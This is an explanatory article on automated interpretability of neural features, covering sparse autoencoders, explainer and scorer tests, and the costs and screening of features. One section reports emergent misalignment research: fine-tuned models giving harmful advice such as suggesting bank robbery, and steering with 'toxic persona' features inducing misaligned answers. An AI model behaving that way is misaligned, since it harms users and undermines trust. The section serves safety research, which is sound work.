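# Screening and explaining neural features: what automated interpretability costs and how to spend the budget

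## Neural features and how language models explain them

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short descriptions of what happens inside another. It usually describes features, which are learned units that are each active on some text and inactive on nearly all the rest. One feature might respond to Arabic script, another to the word "stop" when it comes after "don't". Researchers can now extract hundreds of thousands of features from one model, sometimes millions, which is too many for any team of people to read through. Instead, a second model, the explainer, writes a label for each feature, and a scorer (often the same model in a separate call) tests the label against text. Both steps require money or compute for every feature, and much of the practical work in the field is about how to allocate it.

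### Why single neurons are hard to label

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a long list of numbers called activations. Each neuron in the network supplies one of these numbers. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. This makes them hard to label, although they are the obvious candidates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an accurate label would have to list them all.

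The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. This works because few concepts are present at once. A model may be able to detect millions or even billions of concepts (Google DeepMind, 2024), but any one activation mixes only a handful.

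Crowding may not be the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings even though nothing forces the neuron to combine them. This result helped persuade the team to stop trying to train models with single-meaning neurons and to decompose trained models instead.

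### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does the taking apart. It receives an activation vector *x* with *n* entries, turns it into a much longer list of *M* feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper on Google's open set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, write the two halves as

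$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. The function σ sets every value below a threshold to zero, and the *i*-th entry of *f* is the strength of feature *i* on this token. The second line is the decoder, a weighted sum in which each active feature adds a direction, given by one column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. These columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the number or strength of active features.

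*Towards Monosemanticity* describes a feature that is more specific to Arabic script than any neuron in the model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The closest neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. However, Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the feature is strongly active and only 25% of those on which it is barely active. A label that fits a feature's strong activity can therefore be wrong about much of its weaker activity.

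Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that features are meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still be uninformative. Training gives each feature an index number, a direction and a record of where it fires, but no name, so a person or a language model has to write the label.

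A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the output of one of the model's MLP layers from that layer's input, rather than reconstruct its own input. MLP layers are the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder as a wider, sparser replacement for one. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the model at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this design in *Circuit Tracing* to follow chains of features from a prompt to the model's answer. The difference between sparse autoencoders and transcoders matters little for labelling, since both produce a long list of features with a record of their activations on text.

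### One feature through the pipeline

Most current work follows the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025). One of their example features fires on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat".

Automated interpretation begins with running the subject model, the one under study, over a large amount of text. Paulo and colleagues ran theirs over 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 text collection, in stretches of 256 tokens, and stored the feature activations. A single run collects activations for every feature in the dictionary. Most features are inactive on any given token. In their 131,072-feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30 to 66 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

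Next, a program picks the evidence examples for the feature, the excerpts that the explainer will see. Paulo and colleagues used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used 49, with a more deliberate mixture:

- ten from the feature's strongest activations;
- two from each of 12 weaker bands;
- five random excerpts;
- ten in which the feature's favourite tokens turn up in other contexts.

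The excerpts then go into a prompt with the active tokens between markers and their strengths listed underneath, along with an instruction to describe concisely what they share. The prompt includes a worked example, in which the sample answer for "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." For the feature that fires on "circle back", the explainer gave prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A person would probably have written "going back". The explainer's version is wordier and somewhat broader, which is fairly typical.

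The last step is to test the explanation on other excerpts. The explainer was given only a sample, so its description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it would predict activity wherever the word appears, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". To catch both errors, a useful test needs text on which the feature does not activate as well as text on which it does.

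### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Three tests dominate, and all of them ask how well a scorer can predict the feature's behaviour from the explanation alone.

In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and several whole excerpts, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each excerpt. Paulo and colleagues' sample prompt uses a feature for tight ends, a position in American football. The scorer should say yes to a photo caption about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to a line about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The score is often balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active excerpts the scorer accepts and the share of inactive excerpts it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

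**Fuzzing** tests an explanation on individual tokens. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. If "tight end" is marked in the Gronkowski caption, the right answer is yes. The answer is no when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though the sentence is about football. EleutherAI's first version of the test created incorrect examples by marking tokens on which the feature was inactive, about as many per excerpt as in the correct examples.

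**Simulation** is the oldest of the three and the most demanding. The scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the true activations. If *a*<sub>st</sub> is the true activation on token *t* of excerpt *s*, and *â*<sub>st</sub> the prediction, then the formula, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives it, is

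$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

with the sums running over all tokens of all excerpts together. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. Only the pattern counts: a scorer that doubles every prediction gets the same result. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation mentions conjunctions and logical operators. On the phrase "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the scorer correctly put the activity on "plus" and nowhere else.

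The tests can give very different scores to the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues report a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19 for a feature that the explainer described as web addresses with query parameters. Recognising a marked link is much easier than identifying which fragments of the link the feature fires on.

All three tests also check only where a feature is active, not what it does. Another feature in the same paper makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple pattern in the text triggers it. An explanation of the triggering text had a detection score of only 0.6, though the feature's effect would have been easy to describe.

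### From GPT-2 neurons to an open pipeline

The explain-then-test method was applied to neurons before it was applied to dictionaries. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. OpenAI's announcement of the work reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI listed polysemantic neurons and heavy compute use among the method's limits. High scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fire on all the text that mentions the concept in their explanation, and only on that text. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

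Five months after Bills and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues applied the same method to dictionary features. They used a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One author blindly rated the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale that ran to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Explanations written by the language model Claude 2 also predicted activations on unseen text much better for features than for neurons.

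The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights, and its features got a higher median automated score than those from the original model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on only one particular token, which made them trivially easy to describe. A good score is therefore evidence that a feature is easy to describe, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature for anything interesting.

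Simulation was too expensive for large dictionaries, so in July 2024 EleutherAI released an open pipeline that used detection and fuzzing as cheaper tests, with open-weight Llama models as explainer and scorer. Paulo and colleagues turned it into the 2025 paper and a software library, delphi. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of how interpretable sparse autoencoders are now rely on the explain-and-score procedure, but it also finds that the scores shift a good deal with the choice of corpus and examples. Some alternatives skip collecting excerpts, but *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces one, still describes explanation as based mainly on observed activity.

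### The size of the job

Dictionaries have grown much faster than anyone's capacity to read them.

| Source | Subject model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer model, 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 per layer, about 5.5 million over 42 layers |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M and 1B, cross-layer transcoders | 262,144 or 524,288 over all layers |
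| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer transcoders | 300,000 to 30 million over all layers |

A person who spent one minute on each of the 5.5 million Gemma 2 features would need about 46 working years. A language model is faster, but at 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature it would have to read about 7 billion tokens, and writing and scoring the explanations would add more.

The total bill has a simple shape:

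$$C \approx C_0 + N\,\bigl(e(k) + s(m)\bigr)$$

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of running the subject model over the corpus, which hardly depends on how many features are explained. *N* is the number of features explained. The bracketed term is the cost per feature, which is the cost *e* of explaining it from *k* evidence examples plus the cost *s* of testing the explanation on *m* excerpts. A fixed budget can go toward more features, more evidence per feature, a better explainer, or more testing. Because *N* multiplies the bracketed cost, a team that explains half as many features can spend twice as much on each.

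This is why a screen is useful. A screen is a measure that takes little compute, so a program can calculate it for every feature to choose a shortlist for the explainer. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains only 200 features per dictionary: the 100 whose removal does the most damage and, for comparison, 100 random active ones.

Even a pipeline that tries to explain every feature unintentionally screens some out, because a feature that never fires on the corpus gives the explainer no evidence. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries with 131,072 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. When they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionaries' training data, that share fell to 1%.

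## What one explanation costs

Any feature that fires on the corpus can go to the explainer, and it costs money from that point on. Published costs for explaining and testing a single feature range from under a tenth of a cent to more than 9 cents. At those rates, a dictionary of half a million features would cost between about $450 and $49,000. Much of the variation comes from the testing.

### The cost formula, term by term

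In the formula *C* ≈ *C*<sub>0</sub> + *N*(*e*(*k*) + *s*(*m*)), the two terms inside the brackets are token counts multiplied by prices. Companies that sell access to language models charge one rate for input tokens, which the model reads, and a rate several times higher for output tokens, which it writes. Explaining one feature therefore costs

$$e(k) = p_{\text{in}}\,(F + kL) + p_{\text{out}}\,R$$

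Here *F* is the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, which contains the instructions and worked examples that are the same for every feature. Each of the *k* evidence examples takes *L* tokens, the explainer's reply takes *R* tokens, and the *p*'s are prices per token. In the first version of EleutherAI's pipeline, the fixed part was 397 tokens, the material specific to one feature averaged 566, and the reply averaged 30.

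Testing has a similar formula, except that the fixed prompt comes back many times, because the scorer usually reads only a few excerpts per call:

$$s(m) = q_{\text{in}}\left(\frac{m}{b}\,G + mL'\right) + q_{\text{out}}\,S$$

The test uses *m* excerpts of *L*′ tokens each, with *b* excerpts per call. Every call includes a fixed prompt of *G* tokens, and the calls produce *S* output tokens in total. The *q*'s are the scorer's prices. Paulo and colleagues put five excerpts in each call, so a test on 100 excerpts sends the fixed prompt 20 times. In their fuzzing test, the repeated prompt makes up 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens.

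A screen has its own cost, which a team pays once for the whole dictionary of *M* features. It saves money as long as

$$C_{\text{screen}} < (M - N)\,\bigl(e(k) + s(m)\bigr)$$

Large dictionaries strengthen the case for a screen, and cheap explanations weaken it.

### The shared pass over the corpus

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A 9-billion-parameter model processing 10 million tokens therefore needs about 2 × 9 billion × 10 million operations, or 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

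Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so the encoder of a 131,072-feature dictionary has about 470 million weights. With one dictionary for each of the 42 layers, the encoders hold nearly 20 billion weights, about twice as many as the model. The whole pass, including the encoders, takes roughly 5.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A GPU that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would finish in a little over an hour and a half, which costs about $3 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

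The shared pass takes about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per feature when spread over 5.5 million features. A 70-billion-parameter explainer that reads 1,280 tokens of evidence performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, some 1,700 times as many. The pass therefore adds almost nothing to the compute needed to explain a whole dictionary.

Collecting activations takes a larger share of the budget when the shortlist is very short, but it still costs little. The cost grows with the corpus. A team that wants to catch rare features may need a billion tokens instead of 10 million, which would take about 160 GPU-hours, or $320 at the same rental price. Storage may be the bigger problem. Across the 42 Gemma dictionaries, about 1,800 features are active on an average token, so 10 million tokens produce about 18 billion activations. At eight bytes each, they take up about 150 gigabytes.

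### A worked case: $0.0235 per feature

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the cost per feature. Its method explains only the transcoder features that matter to a chosen task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes each explanation from the 40 excerpts on which the feature is most active. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then tests the explanation by writing synthetic examples from it alone, to see whether they activate the feature, and by reading 250 real sentences from Wikipedia.

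Chen and colleagues report the token counts and a total cost of about $0.0235 per feature. Applying the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5 mini* product pages to those counts gives the same total.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer input | 4,000 | $1.75 | $0.0070 |
| Explainer output | 200 | $14.00 | $0.0028 |
| Scorer input | 22,650 | $0.25 | $0.0057 |
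| Scorer output | 4,000 | $2.00 | $0.0080 |
| Total | 30,850 | | $0.0235 |

Testing accounts for 58% of the cost, even though the scorer's tokens cost a seventh as much as the explainer's. If GPT-5.2 had done both jobs, testing would have cost 9.6 cents out of 10.5, or 91%. The text that the scorer writes is the largest item in the table. Giving the explainer 40 excerpts instead of 10, at 32 tokens each, adds only about 0.17 cents.

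At $0.0235 per feature, explaining all 524,288 features in the Llama 3.2 1B dictionary would cost $12,321, and explaining all 425,984 for Gemma 2 2B would cost $10,011. Chen and colleagues calculated these totals without running the full sweeps, then compared them with the $103 and $94 it cost to explain their shortlists of about 4,400 and 4,000 features. Shortlisting reduced the cost 119-fold for Llama and 106-fold for Gemma.

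Much of that saving comes from reuse. The Llama dictionary averages 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt (a feature that is active on three tokens counts three times). Explaining them all would cost up to $98. Chen and colleagues keep at most 100 occurrences per prompt, which caps the cost at $2.35. Over 2,000 prompts, that cap would allow 200,000 occurrences, but many are repeats of the same features, so only about 4,400 different features need an explanation. This lowers the average cost to about 5 cents per prompt.

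The 119-fold figure leaves out the GPU time for choosing the features, which Chen and colleagues put at about 24 hours on a single Nvidia A40 for 2,000 prompts. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, that adds $12 to the $103 for the explanations. A slower method they tried, which disables features one at a time, took around 200 hours and would cost about as much as the explanations at the same rate.

The other qualification is that a full sweep yields a labelled dictionary that a team can consult for any later question, while the shortlist covers one task. Someone who planned to study a hundred unrelated behaviours might spend nearly as much on a hundred shortlists as on the sweep, unless the lists overlapped heavily. They probably would overlap somewhat, since features for punctuation or common names must matter to many tasks, but Chen and colleagues don't measure the overlap.

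### Five dollars to explain, forty-five to test

Testing took an even larger share of the cost in a study of features that respond to a particular language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report spending about $50 on 540 features, with $5 going to the explanations and $45 to scoring them. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after reading 40 excerpts per feature. Scoring used two tests, detection and fuzzing, with 100 excerpts for each.

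Andrylie and colleagues paid 0.9 cents per feature for explanation and 8.3 cents for testing. The explanation cost is close to the 0.98 cents Chen and colleagues report, although the explainer was a different model and the prices were a year older. The testing cost is six times Chen and colleagues' figure, probably because the scorer was a more expensive model. By Paulo and colleagues' token counts, detection and fuzzing on 100 excerpts each take about 36,600 input tokens in total. If Andrylie and colleagues' prompts were about as long, they paid roughly $2.30 per million tokens for scoring, which is what a full-size model costs and about nine times the rate for GPT-5 mini.

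The 540 features came from a pool of about two million. At the same cost per feature, the whole pool would have come to about $194,000. Andrylie and colleagues cheaply selected the features they wanted by how often each one fired in each of 15 languages. Without that selection, they could hardly have done the study at the same level of testing.

### EleutherAI's totals from 2024

People still cite some older, much lower figures. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.57 cents per feature). It put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000.

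The totals are low partly because they include very little testing. EleutherAI's price table lists $3,400 per million features for explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $2,540 for scoring them by detection or fuzzing. For 1.5 million features, the two add up to $8,910, close to the published $8,500. But the scoring price covers only five excerpts per feature, while EleutherAI used 70 per test in its own experiments. One 70-excerpt test per feature would have raised the Claude total to about $58,000.

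The comparison with earlier methods is more reliable than the totals. The table also lists simulation on five excerpts at $96,000 per million features, so switching from simulation to detection or fuzzing cuts the scoring cost by a factor of nearly 40.

### Does a million explanations cost $200?

Paulo and colleagues write that their setup, with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, "would cost $200 to interpret 1 million features". Even for explanations alone, without scoring, that figure looks too low.

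Forty excerpts of 32 tokens give 1,280 tokens of evidence per feature, or 1.28 billion for a million features. In the paper's table of scoring costs, fuzzing 100,000 features with Llama 70B takes about 1.98 billion tokens and costs $676, or 34 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the evidence alone for a million features costs about $436. Adding a fixed prompt and a reply of the size that EleutherAI measured in 2024 raises the cost to about $580. Paulo and colleagues also list the strength of every active token after each excerpt, which would raise the cost further.

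The paper's $200 figure may come from multiplying the number of tokens of evidence by a small model's price, but this is a guess. EleutherAI's 2024 table lists a cost of $160 for a million explanations by GPT-4o mini, a small model, or about 16 cents per million tokens. At that rate, 1.28 billion tokens cost $206.

When planning a budget, misjudging the cost of generating explanations by a factor of two or three matters less than leaving out the cost of testing them. At the prices in Paulo and colleagues' table, detection and fuzzing on 100 excerpts each would cost $12,640 for the same million features. Someone who budgeted $200 to explain and test them would need more than 60 times that amount.

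The four accounts look like this per feature, with the explanation cost for Paulo and colleagues estimated as above:

| Source | Models | Explaining | Testing | Excerpts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 cents | 0.25 cents | 5 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | about 0.06 cents | 1.26 cents | 200 |
| Andrylie and colleagues | GPT-4.1 as explainer | 0.93 cents | 8.33 cents | 200 |
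| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini | 0.98 cents | 1.37 cents | 250, plus synthetic examples |

A quoted cost per feature means little without the last column and the name of the scorer.

### What moves the bill

**Prompt caching** is a discount on text that the provider has recently processed. For both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Caching helps scoring most, because scoring prompts repeat the same instructions. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, a 90% discount on the repeated tokens would cut the input bill by 65%. In explaining, only the fixed prompt repeats, which was 41% of the input in EleutherAI's measurements. Adding more evidence per feature shrinks that share.

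Newer price lists add a charge for putting text into the cache. In OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, storing a prompt for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price and each later use costs 5% to 10% of the normal price, so caching saves money from the second call. A pipeline gets these savings only if it puts the fixed instructions first and runs its calls close together, so the order of the prompt is worth checking before a large run.

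**Batch processing** is the simplest saving, since nobody needs an explanation within seconds. OpenAI offers a batch endpoint for GPT-5.2, and its price list has half-price rates for several newer models. Another November version, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, also lists discounts of 30% for eligible background requests that can wait two hours and 40% for those that can wait eight. Chen and colleagues calculated their $0.0235 per feature at standard prices, so half-price rates would reduce it to about 1.2 cents and the cost of the full Llama sweep to about $6,200. The half-price rates also apply to cached input, so a team can combine the two discounts.

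Reasoning tokens can undo these savings. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. GPT-5.2 doesn't reason unless the user asks for it, and Chen and colleagues' 200 output tokens per explanation leave little room for any. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens first would raise the cost of an explanation from 1.0 to 2.4 cents. There is little evidence that reasoning improves explanations, though the tests used older models told to think step by step. Paulo and colleagues found that such prompting left the median fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered the detection score from 0.74 to 0.73. EleutherAI had found that it led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

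**Local models** require GPU time instead of a payment per token. EleutherAI ran a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, and measured 3.1 seconds per explanation and 4.3 seconds per five-excerpt test. Explaining and testing features one at a time would take about nine hours for a shortlist of 4,400 and 86 days for a million. At an assumed 50 cents per GPU-hour, each feature costs about 0.1 cents, about the same as EleutherAI's estimate for buying access to Llama. A rented GPU may therefore not save money over a cheap hosted model unless it runs many requests in parallel. For a group that already owns the hardware, the main constraint is waiting time, which screening can reduce from months to hours.

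### Falling prices and the case for screening

These figures will date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. That is far faster than their average.

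The average comes from Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold per year, with about 3-fold from more efficient algorithms. Neither study covers a task like labelling features, so the rate for that task could be higher or lower.

A team gets these savings only if it switches to the cheapest model that is still good enough. On its page for GPT-5 mini, OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for most new high-volume work. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, compared with $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini. If Chen and colleagues' pipeline used Terra as the scorer and GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 and $10, as the explainer, the same token counts would cost 5.3 cents per feature, more than twice the original sum.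 Using GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on the list at $0.10 and $0.50, in both roles would reduce this to about 0.5 cents. A team could test whether Luna's explanations and scores are as good on a few hundred features before it commits to a full run.

If the unit cost falls 13-fold per year, the $12,321 sweep of the Llama dictionary would cost about $950 after one year and $73 after two. At a 5-fold rate, those figures would be about $2,500 and $490. The shortlist would still be 119 times cheaper, but the dollar savings would eventually be too small to cover the cost of building a screen.

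By the inequality at the start of the section, a screen that costs $12 in GPU time and keeps about 520,000 features from being explained saves money until the unit cost drops below 0.0023 cents, about a thousandth of Chen and colleagues' figure. If GPU prices stayed the same, the unit cost would take a little under three years to fall that far at the 13-fold rate and more than four at the 5-fold rate. In practice most teams would stop caring much earlier, because a saving of a few hundred dollars is less than the cost of an engineer's day. For a dictionary of this size, the purely financial argument for screening may last only another year or two.

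Cost remains a constraint for longer with the largest dictionaries, and falling prices have not so far made it cheap to label every feature in them. At $0.0235 per feature, explaining and testing the 30 million features in the biggest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost $705,000, and still about $54,000 after a 13-fold fall in price. That dictionary is about 230 times the size of the largest one in Bricken and colleagues' work, published less than two years earlier. A 13-fold annual fall in price would cut the cost per feature at most 169-fold over two years, which is less than the growth in size. Two dictionaries are too few to establish a trend, however, and researchers need not keep training bigger ones.

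When tokens get cheaper, a team can explain more features or use more tokens on each one. At $0.0235 per feature, $1,000 covers about 42,500 features. After a 13-fold fall in price, it would cover the entire Llama dictionary, or the same 42,500 features with 13 times as many tokens for each. The second option will often be the better use of the money, because some of the low published figures include little testing.

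## Screening for features that matter to a behaviour

A team often wants to understand only one behaviour, such as how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence. A relevance screen ranks features by how strongly they relate to that behaviour and sends the top-ranked features to the explainer. Researchers use five main kinds of ranking. The kind that uses the most compute needs several thousand times as much as the kind that uses the least, but it is not the best of the five.

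The natural unit of compute is a forward pass, which is one run of the subject model over a text. A backward pass calculates how the output would respond to small changes inside the model, and it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The table gives the compute needed for 2,000 prompts, assuming each has 4,188 active feature occurrences, the average Chen and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 1B.

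| Ranking | What the program runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | each prompt once | 2,000 | 0 |
| Difference in mean activation | each prompt under two conditions | 4,000 | 0 |
| Sparse probe | each labelled text once, then a regression | 2,000 | 0 |
| Gradient attribution | each prompt and an altered copy | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Ablation | each prompt once per active feature | about 8.4 million | 0 |

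### Activation size

The simplest ranking orders features by how strongly they fire on the prompts. A pipeline that has run the dictionary over the prompts already has these numbers, so the ranking takes almost no extra compute. But a feature can fire strongly without affecting the behaviour. Features for punctuation or for the start of a text may fire strongly on every prompt and rank above weaker features that influence the answer. When Chen and colleagues compared five rankings, ranking by firing strength came last in every test that kept 200 or fewer features per prompt.

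### Differences between datasets or models

Subtracting a baseline removes much of this clutter. For feature *j*, the score is

$$d_j = \bar{a}_j(A) - \bar{a}_j(B)$$

where the bars are average activations, *A* is a set of texts that show the behaviour and *B* is a set that doesn't. A punctuation feature fires about equally on both, so it scores near zero.

Andrylie and colleagues extended the idea in the screen for their 15 languages by counting how often each feature fired instead of measuring how strongly. They kept a feature if, in some language, it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples, and if its rate in every other language was less than half its highest rate. This took forward passes over 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language.

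The explanations sometimes left out what the screen had found. Two of the 540 selected features fire mainly on English, but neither explanation mentions English. One describes structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers and dates, and the other describes conversational and narrative fragments. The explainer probably missed the language because it was given only excerpts on which the feature was active and had no other language to compare them with. A pipeline could preserve this information by storing the screen's result next to each explanation.

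The comparison can also be between two models on the same prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, a copy of GPT-4o that they trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

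Their dictionary had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, averaged each feature's increase over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model with each candidate by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at every token. A grader based on GPT-4o checked the answers for malicious or illegal content. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent, and interpreted only those ten, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3.

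The feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", ranked tenth by increase, so a team that took only the top five would have missed it.

Explaining and testing all 1,000 candidates would have cost about $24, at $0.0235 per feature, so saving money on explanations cannot have been the main reason for the steering stage. Steering probably costs more, because testing each candidate on 44 prompts requires generating and grading at least 44,000 answers. But it gave the researchers evidence that the features cause the behaviour. Subtracting the same features from misaligned models also made them less misaligned.

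Ranking features by how much their activation increased leaves out those that the training suppressed. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation fell most. It found that several represented helpful-assistant personas and were causally linked to aligned behaviour. Ranking by the absolute size of the change would include both increases and decreases.

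*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and also found that some features became stronger (jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception) and others weaker (safety and assistant identity). Steering with a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

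This kind of screen needs models from both before and after the change. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) have since turned to attribution to look for the features behind particular bad answers.

### A sparse probe

If every text has a label, a regression can choose the features. The usual choice is the lasso, which solves

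$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Zw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here *Z* holds the feature activations on *N* texts, *y* holds the labels, and *w* has one weight per feature. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The features with nonzero weights form the shortlist, and a larger λ makes it shorter.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method called HypotheSAEs on this step. They look for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They adjust λ until as many features remain as they want hypotheses, and GPT-4o then explains only those features. For each one, it reads ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names a concept that separates them. It writes several versions of each explanation,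 and a smaller model tests them on 200 texts to pick the best. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

Selecting features before explaining them is only safe if a predictive feature leads to a predictive explanation, and Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much can be lost. Let *S*(*Z*) be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Let *S*(*Ẑ*) be the same difference between texts that contain the concept in the explanation and texts that don't. Then

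$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \omega, \qquad \omega = \frac{1 - \min(r, p)}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where *r* is how often the concept is present when the feature fires and *p* is how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

Suppose a feature separates outcomes by 0.30, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. If *r* and *p* are both 0.9, then ω is about 0.11, so the explanation must separate outcomes by at least 0.19. If they are both 0.7, ω is about 0.32, which is larger than 0.30, so the explanation may not separate outcomes at all even though the feature does.

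Of the method's 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. The method also cost less than a tenth as much as recent methods that have a language model propose and check concepts directly. Those methods need a model call to check each concept on each text, while a dictionary computes every feature's activation in one pass. But the dictionary was trained on text embeddings, numerical summaries of whole texts, so its features describe the texts rather than the workings of a language model under study.

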